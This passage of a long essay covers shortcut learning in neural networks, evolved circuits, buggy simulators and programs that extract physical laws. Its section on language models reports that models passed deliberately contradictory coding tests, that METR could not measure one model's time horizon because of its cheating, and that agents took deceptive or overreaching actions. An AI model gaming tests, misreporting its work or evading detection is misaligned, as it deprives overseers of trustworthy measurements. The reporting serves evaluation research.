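The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network scored on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on, but its scores on Indiana's X-rays did not improve. This is good evidence that the network used the hospital as a cue. It is weaker evidence that the cue made the network worse elsewhere, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the margins of error on the Indiana scores overlap. In the first experiment, the network trained on both sites had the highest Indiana score of the three, so it had learned something about pneumonia, but much less than one would infer from its score of 0.931 at the training sites. The labels may also have contributed to the gap between its scores, since the software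 that labelled the Mount Sinai reports counted a case as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

A test at another hospital can expose only the shortcuts that fail there. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A network that detects the tubes might score well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

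### Why training favours the easy cue

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how reliably a cue predicts the answer from how available it is, meaning how easily a network can extract it. They generated data with two cues, one right 90 percent of the time and the other 85 percent, and made the less reliable cue 64 times larger in the input. Networks relied on the less reliable cue more than the best statistical classifier would, and the effect was stronger in deeper networks. In pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both hinted at the answer, the network followed the circle's colour when the circle was large enough, even though the square's colour was more reliable. Backgrounds usually fill more of a photograph than the animal does, which may be why networks use them so readily.

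Simplicity matters as well as size. In synthetic tests, *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) found that networks used only the simplest cue even when every cue predicted the answer perfectly. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) found that networks consistently prefer some equally valid cues to others, such as colour to orientation. Its explanation is that many more settings of a network's weights produce rules with short descriptions than rules with long ones, so training is more likely to reach a short one. Solomonoff induction also favours short descriptions. That preference was supposed to lead a learner to the laws of physics, but here it leads away from the intended solution, because "green below" is simpler to describe than the shape of a cow.

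Once a network has learned the easy cue, further training does less to teach it other cues. For two categories, the usual training loss (the number that training tries to reduce) on one picture is log(1 + e^(−*m*)), where the margin *m* is positive when the answer is right and grows with the network's confidence in the right answer. The picture changes the weights in proportion to the steepness of this curve, 1/(1 + e^*m*), which is 0.5 at the start, when *m* is 0, and shrinks as *m* grows.

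In the invented example, the loss slopes on the 1,000 training pictures total 500 at the start. Suppose the network first learns the ground cue as well as that cue allows. Its margin is then about 2.94 on the 950 pictures where the ground is right, with a slope of 0.05 each, and −2.94 on the other 50, with a slope of 0.95 each. The total is now 47.5 + 47.5 = 95. If shape is equally reliable on both kinds of ground, the training signal for learning shape has fallen to 19 percent of its starting value, and half of it comes from the 50 exceptions. A large network can memorise those 50 pictures by their incidental details, which leaves hardly any signal for learning shape.

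*Gradient Starvation* (2020) names this effect and proves that it occurs in a simplified model of a network. In one demonstration, a small network had to separate two groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, it learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After a slight shift opened a narrow gap between the groups, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training and several standard adjustments did not change this.

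### Does the fault lie in the data?

One could object that the learner in these examples has done nothing wrong. On the cow pictures, classifying by the ground works better than classifying by shape, and no learner could tell from those pictures alone that the designers cared about shape. The pneumonia experiment supports this view, since the gap between performance at home and in Indiana almost vanished when both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate.

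A model can take a shortcut even when the shortcut doesn't improve prediction, so the objection doesn't hold generally. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Each of their 1,000 training examples was a list of 300 numbers. One number gave the correct answer every time. Another was ten times larger and right 90 percent of the time, and the remaining 298 were noise. A linear model needed only the perfect number. After training, it classified every training example correctly, but it was right less than 40 percent of the time on test examples in which the larger number was usually wrong. It had used the larger number for most of the training examples and memorised the exceptions using the noise.

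They trace this to the loss, which keeps falling as margins grow. Training tends towards the smallest weights that give every example a sufficient margin. This favours larger cues, because a cue ten times larger needs only a tenth of the weight. When they replaced the loss with one that rises again once a margin passes a set point, the same model reached nearly perfect test accuracy on the same kind of data, so the data cannot have been the whole problem.

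Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. Puli and colleagues argue that a key assumption in *Gradient Starvation* fails for their linear model, even though the paper's remedy works on that model. Hermann and colleagues found linear models relatively free of bias towards available cues, but their data had no extra noise that a model could use to memorise exceptions. The evidence suggests that both the data and the learner are responsible, since the learner's inductive bias determines whether it takes a shortcut that exists in the data. Data from physics are closer to Puli's case than to the cow images, because the true law fits them to within the measurement error, yet a network may still settle on a different rule.

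### What remedies achieve

Researchers usually judge remedies by worst-group accuracy. They divide the test pictures into groups such as cows on grass and cows on sand, and report the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. Puli and colleagues compared ordinary training with four modified losses on three standard tasks:

| Task and misleading cue | Ordinary training | Best modified loss |
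|---|---|---|
| Water birds or land birds; background | 70.8% | 80.5% |
| Blond hair or not; gender | 72.8% | 82.8% |
| Toxic online comments; mentions of demographic groups | 60.1% | 69.9% |

These are useful gains, though about 17 to 30 percent of the answers in the worst group are still wrong.

Another approach retrains only a network's last layer, because a network that relies on the wrong cue may still have learned the intended one. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that even when a network scored 0 percent on its worst group, a simple classifier could recover the intended cue from the network's internal activity. Retraining the last layer on pictures where the misleading cue no longer predicts the answer greatly improved the results. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) combined this kind of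 retraining with a careful choice of network and earlier training. It reached 97 percent worst-group accuracy on the birds and 92 percent on hair colour, but only 50 percent on a third task.

But people can collect pictures in which a misleading cue fails only if they already know what the cue is. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) objects that it is often unclear where the group labels would come from, that the rare groups are too small to be representative, and that they shrink further when there are several misleading cues. Some methods reportedly need no group labels during training, but according to *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), all the methods it compared still used group information to choose the final model. When Puli and colleagues used no group information at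 all, their best modified loss still reached 76.7 percent on hair colour, while ordinary training fell to 57.5 percent.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) examined a well-known method that gives extra weight to the group the network classifies least accurately. The method generally beat last-layer retraining but improved results less than expected. On one artificial data set, where the network had misclassified nearly all the rare cases, the method corrected about half of them.

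### Newer models

Work from 2025 and 2026 shows that the problem persists beyond the small classifiers in which researchers first studied it. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) examined tasks where fine texture is the better cue and found that networks could still learn to rely on a few coarse patterns of light and dark.

Language models take shortcuts too. BERT, a widely used model from 2018, beat chance at picking the right line of argument partly by relying on the word "not", and Geirhos and colleagues report that its score dropped to chance once researchers removed such cues. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large models that answer questions about pictures, and even the best frequently relied on features that merely tend to accompany the right answer. Fine-tuning on artificial examples helped with misleading patterns that the examples did not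 include, but it lowered overall performance. The paper suggests that the models may depend on shortcuts at a basic level. This may be true, but the trade-off alone is weak evidence for it, because fine-tuning for one purpose often lowers performance on others. The models date from mid-2025 at the latest, and newer ones may do better.

*SPELUNKA* (2026) still describes models that combine vision and language as prone to such errors. The usual way to find these errors is to look for groups of pictures on which a model does badly at a defined task. *SPELUNKA* points out that this method doesn't work when there is no defined task or clear measure of success.

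## Evolved circuits and trained agents that exploited what their designers overlooked

Unlike an image classifier, which can use only the cues in its pictures, a system that tries out designs or actions and gets a score for each one can use anything that affects the score, including physical effects and programming errors that its designers overlooked. Engineers ran into this in the 1990s with evolutionary algorithms. Such an algorithm scores a population of random designs, then fills the next generation with copies and mixtures of the better ones, plus a few random changes. Some of these searches came to rely on physics that nobody had programmed into them, which raises the question of whether they discovered anything like a law.

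### A circuit that told two tones apart

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1997), Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex describes an experiment on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose internal connections software can change. He used a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's grid of cells. Each cell is a simple logic unit linked to its four neighbours, and 1,800 bits specify the whole corner. The circuit had to output a steady high voltage for one of two tones, 1 kHz and 10 kHz, and a steady low voltage for the other.

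A designer would normally time the tones with a clock, or with a capacitor and a resistor, but Thompson supplied neither. A signal crosses a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of even the faster tone lasts 20,000 times as long, and many people thought the task impossible.

Each of the 50 circuits in a generation ran on the real chip for five seconds, receiving five half-second bursts of each tone. Its score was the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. By generation 220, the best circuit did little more than copy its input to its output. By generation 1,400, the best circuit's output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other. At generation 3,500, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, though rare spikes continued until about generation 4,100. Thompson stopped at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks and about 250,000 trials.

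To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held their outputs constant, one after another, and kept each one fixed if the circuit still worked. The circuit needed only 32 cells. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked worse when their outputs were held constant. In one case it failed badly, although the output of that cell's logic unit was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

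Thompson found that the circuit worked perfectly across the 10 °C range it had experienced during evolution, centred on about 31 °C. When he heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, the output occasionally dropped briefly during the 10 kHz tone. When he cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the windows, the output occasionally jumped during the 1 kHz tone. Retellings exaggerate how fragile the circuit was. For example, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) states that it worked only at the specific temperature of the laboratory.

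Moving the design to another region of the same chip lowered the best circuit's score by about 7 percent. Another member of the same population came within 0.1 percent of perfect in the new region, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The circuit also handled tones it had not received before, giving a steady high output above 4.5 kHz and a steady low output below 1.6 kHz. It did the intended task, so it is not a clear case of a shortcut, but it depended on conditions that nobody had specified.

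### An oscillator search that produced a radio

Paul Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without the capacitors that usually set the timing. He used ten transistors on a board of programmable switches, with a target frequency of 25 kHz. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) reports the result.

A random network of transistors almost never oscillates, so a score that rewarded only oscillation gave the search nothing to build on. Layzell therefore rewarded any strong output, even noise. For frequencies above 60 Hz, the score was

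score = *a* + *k*(*f*min/*f*max)(*f*target − |*f*target − *f*|)

where *a* is the strength of the output, *k* is a constant, *f* is the average of 20 frequency readings taken over 2 milliseconds, and *f*min and *f*max are the lowest and highest readings. Suppose the readings average 24 kHz and range from 23 to 25. The frequency part of the score is then 0.92 × 24/25, or 88 percent of its maximum. The formula takes no account of where the signal comes from.

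Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 percent of the target. Some other circuits produced weak signals whose frequency changed rapidly, but they scored well because the signals were steady enough over 2 milliseconds. These circuits had apparently amplified radio signals from nearby PCs. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial. Such a receiver is a shortcut, since it got an oscillator's score without oscillating and would presumably have failed with the PCs switched off.

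Even the real oscillators had odd dependencies. Some stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Replacing the transistors in a typical oscillator with nominally identical parts changed its frequency by as much as 30 percent. In earlier experiments, Layzell's circuits had included the oscilloscope he was measuring them with and stopped working when he disconnected it.

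This kind of work on such chips largely stopped when the manufacturer discontinued Thompson's model and chip makers began to encrypt their configuration formats. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, revived it on a newer chip whose format others had reverse-engineered. They loaded the same hand-made oscillator onto four chips of the same model, and its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of nearly 6 percent. They also evolved a pulse generator, which they scored by counting its pulses over one second. The winning circuit reached the target count, but its pulses came at irregular intervals.

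### Using an effect without knowing a law

Thompson's circuit and the evolved radio both used real physics, but neither produced a statement that anyone could apply elsewhere. The circuit's configuration specifies which cells connect to which, but no relation between, say, charge and time that an engineer could use to design a different circuit. Years later, Bird and Layzell could say only that the circuit's timing relied on a subtle analogue property, "possibly parasitic capacitance", meaning charge that builds up unintentionally between neighbouring parts of a chip. They recognised the evolved radio as a radio because physicists had understood radio waves for more than a century.

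Evolution took only weeks to solve a problem that many people thought had no solution, but it produced a working device rather than a physical law. An unexplained device can be a good starting point for science, as the unexplained part of Mercury's motion was for Einstein. But people would still have to find the law, and the evolved circuits were hard to study. When Layzell simulated his oscillators with all the stray capacitance he expected them to have, they did not oscillate.

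The experiments do show an advantage of working with real hardware. The search made use of radio waves even though nobody had given it any information about them. Bird and Layzell argue that this could not practically happen in a simulation, because the programmer has to decide in advance which influences can reach the circuit and what each one does.

### Simulated bodies that exploited faulty physics

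Another weakness of simulations is that their physics contains mistakes. Lehman and colleagues collected 32 anecdotes from researchers who had watched evolutionary algorithms do something unexpected. They chose these from 90 submissions, so the collection shows what can happen but is weak evidence of how often it does.

In several of the anecdotes, a simulator creates energy that should not exist. In one, a team evolved soft robots made of small cells and rewarded them for moving. To save computing time, the simulator took longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The search settled on bodies with only a few cells, whose lowest cells could sink into the ground before the program detected any contact. The program then pushed them out again, and the robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground. Real ground resists a foot as it presses in, and the energy of any rebound comes from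 that resistance. In the simulator, the cell met no resistance on the way in, so the push added energy. If the push grows in proportion to depth, as with a spring, doubling the time step doubles the depth a cell can reach unopposed and quadruples the energy it gains.

Karl Sims had met a related problem in 1994, when he evolved virtual swimmers. His simulator used Euler's method, which treats velocity and force as constant during each time step Δ*t*. Take a body part that swings like a weight on a spring, and let ω be 2π times the number of swings per second. Each step changes its position *x* and velocity *v* as follows:

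*x* → *x* + *v*Δ*t*

*v* → *v* − ω²*x*Δ*t*

The true energy is proportional to *v*² + ω²*x*² and should stay constant, but substituting the new values shows that every step multiplies it by 1 + ω²Δ*t*². With steps of 0.01 seconds, a part that swings once a second gains 0.4 percent per step, while one that swings ten times a second gains 39 percent. Sims's creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very fast, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

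Other searches exploited faults in a simulation's arithmetic or physical model. A controller for stopping aircraft on a carrier learned to produce a force so large that the number overflowed to zero, which the simulator scored as a perfectly gentle landing. Another search, for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, placed all the atoms at the same point, even though physicists had thoroughly checked its model of the forces. The physicists corrected the model, but the search then broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

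These failures limit any plan to learn physics in simulation. In the soft-robot simulator, the upward push from the ground was as dependable as gravity. A learner trained only there would have no reason to treat gravity as a law and the push as a bug, and more data from the same simulator would support both. Only an out-of-distribution test, in this case a comparison with the real world, could distinguish them. Games such as Go do not have this problem, because the program's rules are the rules of the game.

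Simulation can still save time if real trials correct it. Lehman and colleagues describe a six-legged robot for which researchers first evolved a large collection of gaits in a simulator. When they damaged the real robot, it used this collection to choose which gaits to try, and in less than two minutes it found one that worked. The simulator's physics was good enough to suggest gaits, but the programmers had written it themselves, so the method offers no obvious way to find a law they did not know.

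### Language models that game their tests

Language models that write and run code can also score well without doing the task. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often this happens by altering the tests in two existing sets of programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. The models were supposed to follow the instructions, so every pass meant a model had broken them. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the altered tasks in a set based on realistic software projects, but only 2.9 percent in a set of shorter programming problems.

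Strict instructions to stop and report faulty tests lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 92 percent to 1 percent on another version of the shorter problems. On the realistic projects, stricter wording lowered the rate only from 66 to 54 percent, but letting the model hand the task to a person brought it down to 9 percent. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing but worsened performance on ordinary tasks.

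Ambiguous data doesn't explain these results as easily as it explains the cow pictures, because these models were given the intended solution in writing. They were 2025 models, however, and how often they cheated varied so much with the task and the wording that no single figure describes a model's tendency to cheat.

Such behaviour can greatly distort a measurement. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR calculates this from a model's results on more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses forbidden strategies. It detected more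 cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the tasks' reliable range |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. Discarding the attempts was not neutral, because it left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR judged from other benchmark results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI supplied some of that evidence and had the right to approve the post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

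METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers agents from several companies, finds that on hard tasks they routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish the work or appear to finish it. In its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse behaviour. METR warns that if later models appear to cheat much less, they may simply have become better at avoiding detection.

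## Programs that extract equations from measurements

The evolved circuits used physics but did not produce a statement, such as an equation, that people could apply elsewhere. Since the 1970s, researchers have written programs that turn tables of measurements into equations. These programs are the best evidence that a machine can offer a faster route to a physical law, because some of them recover one of Kepler's or Newton's laws with little data and little computing. But their makers also supplied some of the physics, either openly or without noticing.

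### BACON and Kepler's third law

Pat Langley began the BACON programs at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1970s. The name refers to Francis Bacon, the English philosopher who wanted science to start from tables of observations. The earliest version applies a few simple rules to columns of numbers. If a column has the same value in every row, BACON reports a law. If two columns rise together, it adds a column for their ratio, and if one rises while the other falls, it adds a column for their product.

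These rules lead to Kepler's third law in three steps when applied to modern values for the planets. *D* is a planet's mean distance from the Sun relative to the Earth's, and *P* is its orbital period in years.

| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
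| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.54 | 29.45 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

Distance (*D*) and period (*P*) rise together, so BACON first adds a column for their ratio, *D*/*P*. This ratio falls as *D* rises, so BACON multiplies it by *D* to get *D*²/*P*. That product rises as *D*/*P* falls, so BACON multiplies the two and gets *D*³/*P*², which is constant.

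A computer takes these three steps in an instant, but most of the human work was done before the table existed. Brahe had recorded directions in the sky as seen from a moving Earth, and turning those into distances from the Sun requires assuming that the planets go around it. Once someone has picked these two columns, there is little left to find. If no power is higher than three, *D* and *P* have only 14 essentially different combinations, and choosing one takes less than four bits of information.

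The formula also leaves out the mass of the central body, which Newton's law includes. Jupiter's moons follow the same rule, but in the same units their *D*³/*P*² is about 0.00096 instead of 1, because the constant is proportional to the central body's mass and Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass. Later versions of BACON could assign hidden numbers of this kind to objects, though a person still decided which objects and quantities to tabulate.

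### Symbolic regression

Symbolic regression searches a much larger space of formulas than BACON's rules can reach. A common version works like the evolutionary algorithm behind Thompson's circuit. The user supplies the measured variables and the permitted symbols, such as +, ×, square root and sine. The program starts with random formulas built from these and fits their constants to the data before scoring them. It makes new formulas by changing a symbol or by replacing part of one good formula with part of another. Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues note in *LLM-SRBench* (2025) that the problem is NP-hard, which means roughly that no known method is sure to find the best formula in a reasonable time once formulas get long.

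As the two rules for the falling stone showed, a score based only on accuracy would not be enough. Suppose that someone times the stone again, in the same units, and reads distances of 1.1, 3.9, 9.2 and 15.9 after 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds. Four candidates might be:

| Formula | Symbols | Typical error | Prediction for 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 1 | 5.6 | 7.5 |
| 3.34 × *t* | 3 | 2.2 | 33 |
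| *t* × *t* | 3 | 0.13 | 100 |
| Cubic through all four readings | 13 | 0 | 24 |

The program therefore charges for length, for instance with

score = mean squared error + λ × number of symbols

where a lower score is better. The mean squared error of *t* × *t* is 0.0175, and the cubic has ten more symbols, so *t* × *t* wins whenever λ is above 0.00175. With a smaller λ, the cubic wins. It never differs from *t* × *t* by more than about 0.2 units between the first and last readings but is off by 76 units at 10 seconds, so it is a shortcut.

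Penalizing a formula's length is a computable analogue of Solomonoff's preference for short programs. Many equation-finding programs don't fix the penalty weight λ in advance. They report the most accurate formula of each length, and a person decides how much extra length a gain in accuracy justifies. With either method, a formula's length depends on which symbols the user allowed.

### Conserved quantities from pendulum data

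In 2009, Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson, then at Cornell University, applied symbolic regression to motion-tracking data from real oscillators and pendulums. They searched for conserved quantities rather than a formula that predicts one measured variable from the others. A conserved quantity is a combination of positions and velocities, such as the total energy, that stays constant as the system moves.

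This needs a special criterion, because the number 7 also keeps the same value, and so does sin²*x* + cos²*x*. Their solution was to use rates of change. Take a weight on a spring, with position *x* and velocity *v*. If a function *f*(*x*, *v*) stays constant during the motion, then

(∂*f*/∂*v*) / (∂*f*/∂*x*) = −(d*x*/d*t*) / (d*v*/d*t*)

The program calculates the left side from the candidate formula and the right side from the measurements. The number 7 fails as a candidate because both of its derivatives are zero.

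Schmidt and Lipson reported that their search found Hamiltonians and Lagrangians "without any prior knowledge about physics". A Hamiltonian here is the total energy written as a formula, and a Lagrangian is usually the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. Either one determines how the system moves.

Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, dispute this claim on two grounds. One is that the criterion, as published for systems with more than two variables, cannot tell formulas apart. For a pair of variables *x* and *y*, it compares the measured d*x*/d*y* with the ratio of these two expressions:

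δ*f*/δ*y* = ∂*f*/∂*y* + (∂*f*/∂*x*)(d*x*/d*y*)

δ*f*/δ*x* = ∂*f*/∂*x* + (∂*f*/∂*y*)(d*y*/d*x*)

Multiplying the second by d*x*/d*y* gives the first. Their ratio is therefore d*x*/d*y* whatever *f* is, so every formula gets a perfect score. Hillar and Sommer checked this on the published oscillator data and found that the score did not vary, as expected. They infer that the program used ordinary partial derivatives, as in the formula for the spring, but this is a guess about code they did not write.

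Their more important objection is that the repaired criterion already contains laws of mechanics. With one choice of sign, it follows from Hamilton's equations of motion, and with the other, it amounts to Newton's second law for simple forms of kinetic energy. Schmidt and Lipson's results support this objection. They found the Hamiltonian but not the Lagrangian of a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another), whose kinetic energy does not have the simple form.

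The objection is overstated for a single weight on a spring, though, because there the condition follows from the chain rule of calculus and is equivalent to d*f*/d*t* = 0. Any conserved quantity would satisfy it, even in a world with different mechanics. The objection is much stronger for systems with several moving parts. For example, two equal masses joined by a spring keep their total momentum, *v*₁ + *v*₂, constant, but the criterion, applied to the position and velocity of one of the masses, would reject this quantity and accept the total energy. The criterion therefore includes some physics, because it favours energy over other conserved quantities.

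It also cannot distinguish the energy from its square or any other function of the energy, since all of these are conserved. Hillar and Sommer suspect that the program returned the energy itself because it limited the size of formulas. Despite these limits, the 2009 result is still impressive, because the search recovered a short formula for the energy from the tracked motion of a real, chaotic double pendulum. But the researchers had specified which angles and velocities to use and that something was conserved, and had probably given the program a criterion that already favoured energy.

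### AI Feynman, and gravitation from the solar system

Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published the program AI Feynman in 2020 and openly stated the physics it assumes. It assumes that the variables have known units and that the formula may be symmetric or separable (able to be split into parts with no variables in common). The program trains a neural network to imitate the data, then uses the network to test for symmetry and separability. Given data computed from 100 equations in Richard Feynman's physics lectures, it recovered all 100 equations, whereas the best earlier software they tried recovered 71.

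This helps considerably with Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between two bodies in three dimensions depends on nine quantities: the gravitational constant *G*, two masses and six coordinates.

1. Both sides of an equation must have the same units, so six ratios, such as *m*₂/*m*₁, can replace the nine quantities.
2. Moving both bodies by the same amount does not change the force, so only the differences between their *y* and *z* coordinates matter. That leaves four variables.
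3. The ratio of the masses multiplies everything else, so the program can split it off and treat it separately.
4. The remaining part depends on three variables, and its reciprocal is a simple quadratic polynomial, which is easy to fit.

One of the inputs was *G*, whose units already imply the inverse square. They are m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻², so the only way to combine *G* with masses and a single distance *r* to get a force is *G* times a mass squared divided by *r*², apart from some function of the ratio of the masses. If gravity followed an inverse cube, *G* would have different units. The units of *G* are known only because Newton's law is known.

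In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Pablo Lemos and colleagues came closer to Newton's problem. They trained a neural network on 30 years of positions of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, a record as long as Brahe's. In the network, each pair of bodies exerts a force that depends on their relative position and on one unknown number for each body. Symbolic regression turned the learned force into a formula, which was Newton's law of gravitation, and the unknown numbers matched the bodies' masses. This goes well beyond BACON, since the researchers gave the program neither the masses nor the gravitational constant.

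The researchers supplied Newton's second and third laws, so the network did not have to learn that forces cause acceleration and come in equal and opposite pairs. They also assumed that the law of gravity is the same everywhere and in every direction. These ideas are among the conceptual changes that separate Newton's physics from Kepler's. The data also depended partly on the theory the network was meant to find, because the positions came from NASA tables that astronomers compute by fitting gravitational theory to observations. The positions are therefore much cleaner and more complete than a telescope's readings.

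Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) write in *From Kepler to Newton* that programs of this kind typically "bake in" the physics. That is fair, but some assumptions are much stronger than others. Assuming that space looks the same in every direction is modest, while assuming Newton's second law supplies half the discovery. Researchers make such assumptions because general-purpose networks without them can predict orbits accurately and still miss the force law.

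### Tests in which a remembered formula does not help

Large language models are also supplied with physics in advance, because their training data includes textbooks. Shojaee and colleagues tested a small language model on 100 of the Feynman equations. Its error dropped suddenly within the first few attempts, which suggests that the model was reproducing memorized formulas rather than searching for them.

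LLM-SRBench is a benchmark of 239 problems meant to prevent language models from succeeding by recalling equations they have memorized. Of these, 111 rearrange a known equation so that a different variable is the unknown. For example, the formula for the energy stored in an oscillator, *E* = ¼*mx*²(ω² + ω₀²), becomes a formula for its mass, *m* = 4*E*/(*x*²(ω² + ω₀²)). The other 128 combine familiar terms with invented ones, such as a sine term in an equation for the speed of a chemical reaction.

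The best system found the right formula for 31.5 percent of the rearranged equations. On average, the rearranged equations were harder than original Feynman equations of the same length, as one would expect if memory had helped with the originals. On the problems with invented terms, the best results ranged from 9.9 percent in physics to 28.1 percent in materials science. The tests used language models, such as GPT-4o-mini, that are now well out of date, so the scores are weak evidence of how current systems would perform.

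A method that outputs an equation can evidently still take a shortcut, by fitting the data without finding the right formula. One method matched every test value to within 10 percent on half of the rearranged problems but had the right formula for only 6 percent of them. On the problems with invented terms, every method's errors grew in out-of-distribution tests.

Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) built *NewtonBench* by altering an operator or a number in each of 12 known laws, so that gravity might weaken with the distance to the power 1.5, for example. This produced 108 altered laws, each presented in three settings, for 324 tasks. The models chose their own experiments, such as picking two masses and a distance and getting back the force. In the harder settings, they got only indirect results, such as a body's motion, plus the other equations they needed to work backwards to the law. An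 answer counted as correct if the formula had the right form, whatever its constants.

| Model | Easy law, measured directly | Hard law, measured directly | Hard law in a complex system | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.4% | 83.3% | 29.9% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 66.7% | 13.9% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 29.2% | 3.5% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 5.3% |

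The models could not have recited the altered laws from memory, because no textbook contains them. GPT-4.1, the only model in the table that doesn't reason at length before answering, found very few of them. So by 2025 the better language models could find an unfamiliar law quickly if someone told them what to measure and the measurements were exact. But the known law was still a useful starting point, since even the hard laws were at most six changes away from it.

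Letting the models run code raised GPT-4.1's overall accuracy from 5.3 to 16.1 percent but slightly lowered GPT-5's, from 72.9 to 69.6 percent. Zheng and colleagues suggest that stronger models used the code to polish a formula that was already good enough and stopped looking for a better one, though they call their evidence only suggestive.

### Results from 2026

Newer models do better, but the same gap between fitting the data and finding the law remains. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents 118 problems drawn from current research in six sciences. In one version of each problem, a model gets real data and proposes a formula. In the other, it queries a simulator that runs an altered form of a published law, with noise modelled on the real measurements.

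For the fit to real data, a score of 50 means that a formula predicts as well as the best published one. For the altered laws, 50 means that the model found the published part of the law but none of the new terms, and 100 means that it found the whole law.

| Model | Fit to real data | Scientific validity | Recovery of altered law |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 51.3 | 82.9 | 72.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 80.8 | 58.7 |
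| GPT-5.5 | 50.1 | 81.8 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.6 | 56.0 | 33.5 |

A model that recited the published formula every time would score 50 in the last column, so GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 could have earned most of their scores there from memory. GPT-6 scored clearly higher. On real data, the best models roughly matched the published formulas within 30 rounds of work, which is fast by human standards.

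Memory may also have contributed to the models' results. When Huang and colleagues gave the models only a description of the variables and no data, Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced 44.1 percent of the published formulas. No model reproduced the formulas for 46 of the 118 problems. The models beat the published formula more often on problems where recall was low, so recitation does not explain those successes. Obscure formulas may leave more room for improvement.

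How well a formula fit the data was almost unrelated to whether it made scientific sense. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was also more scientifically valid only 53.6 percent of the time, counting ties in validity as half. On a nuclear physics problem, one model's best-fitting formula included a resonance peak that does not exist. Weaker models often proposed formulas as good as those of the leading models while working on a problem, but submitted worse ones.

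*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) classifies the failures of a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on NewtonBench and a set of chemistry problems. On NewtonBench, the model's most common fault was making a claim that its own data did not support. In about a quarter of the failures on both sets, the model recognised that the evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis. Part of the problem is poor record-keeping, since a procedure that made the model record its hypotheses and the evidence against them improved accuracy on NewtonBench by up to 19.9 percent relative to the best alternative.

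### AI-Newton and the invention of concepts

All these tests give the learner the quantities that matter. In *AI-Newton*, Fang, Jian and colleagues (2025) tried to have a program build the quantities as well. Their system starts with no concept of mass, force or energy. Its data are positions and times, with added noise, from 46 simulated experiments on objects such as balls and springs.

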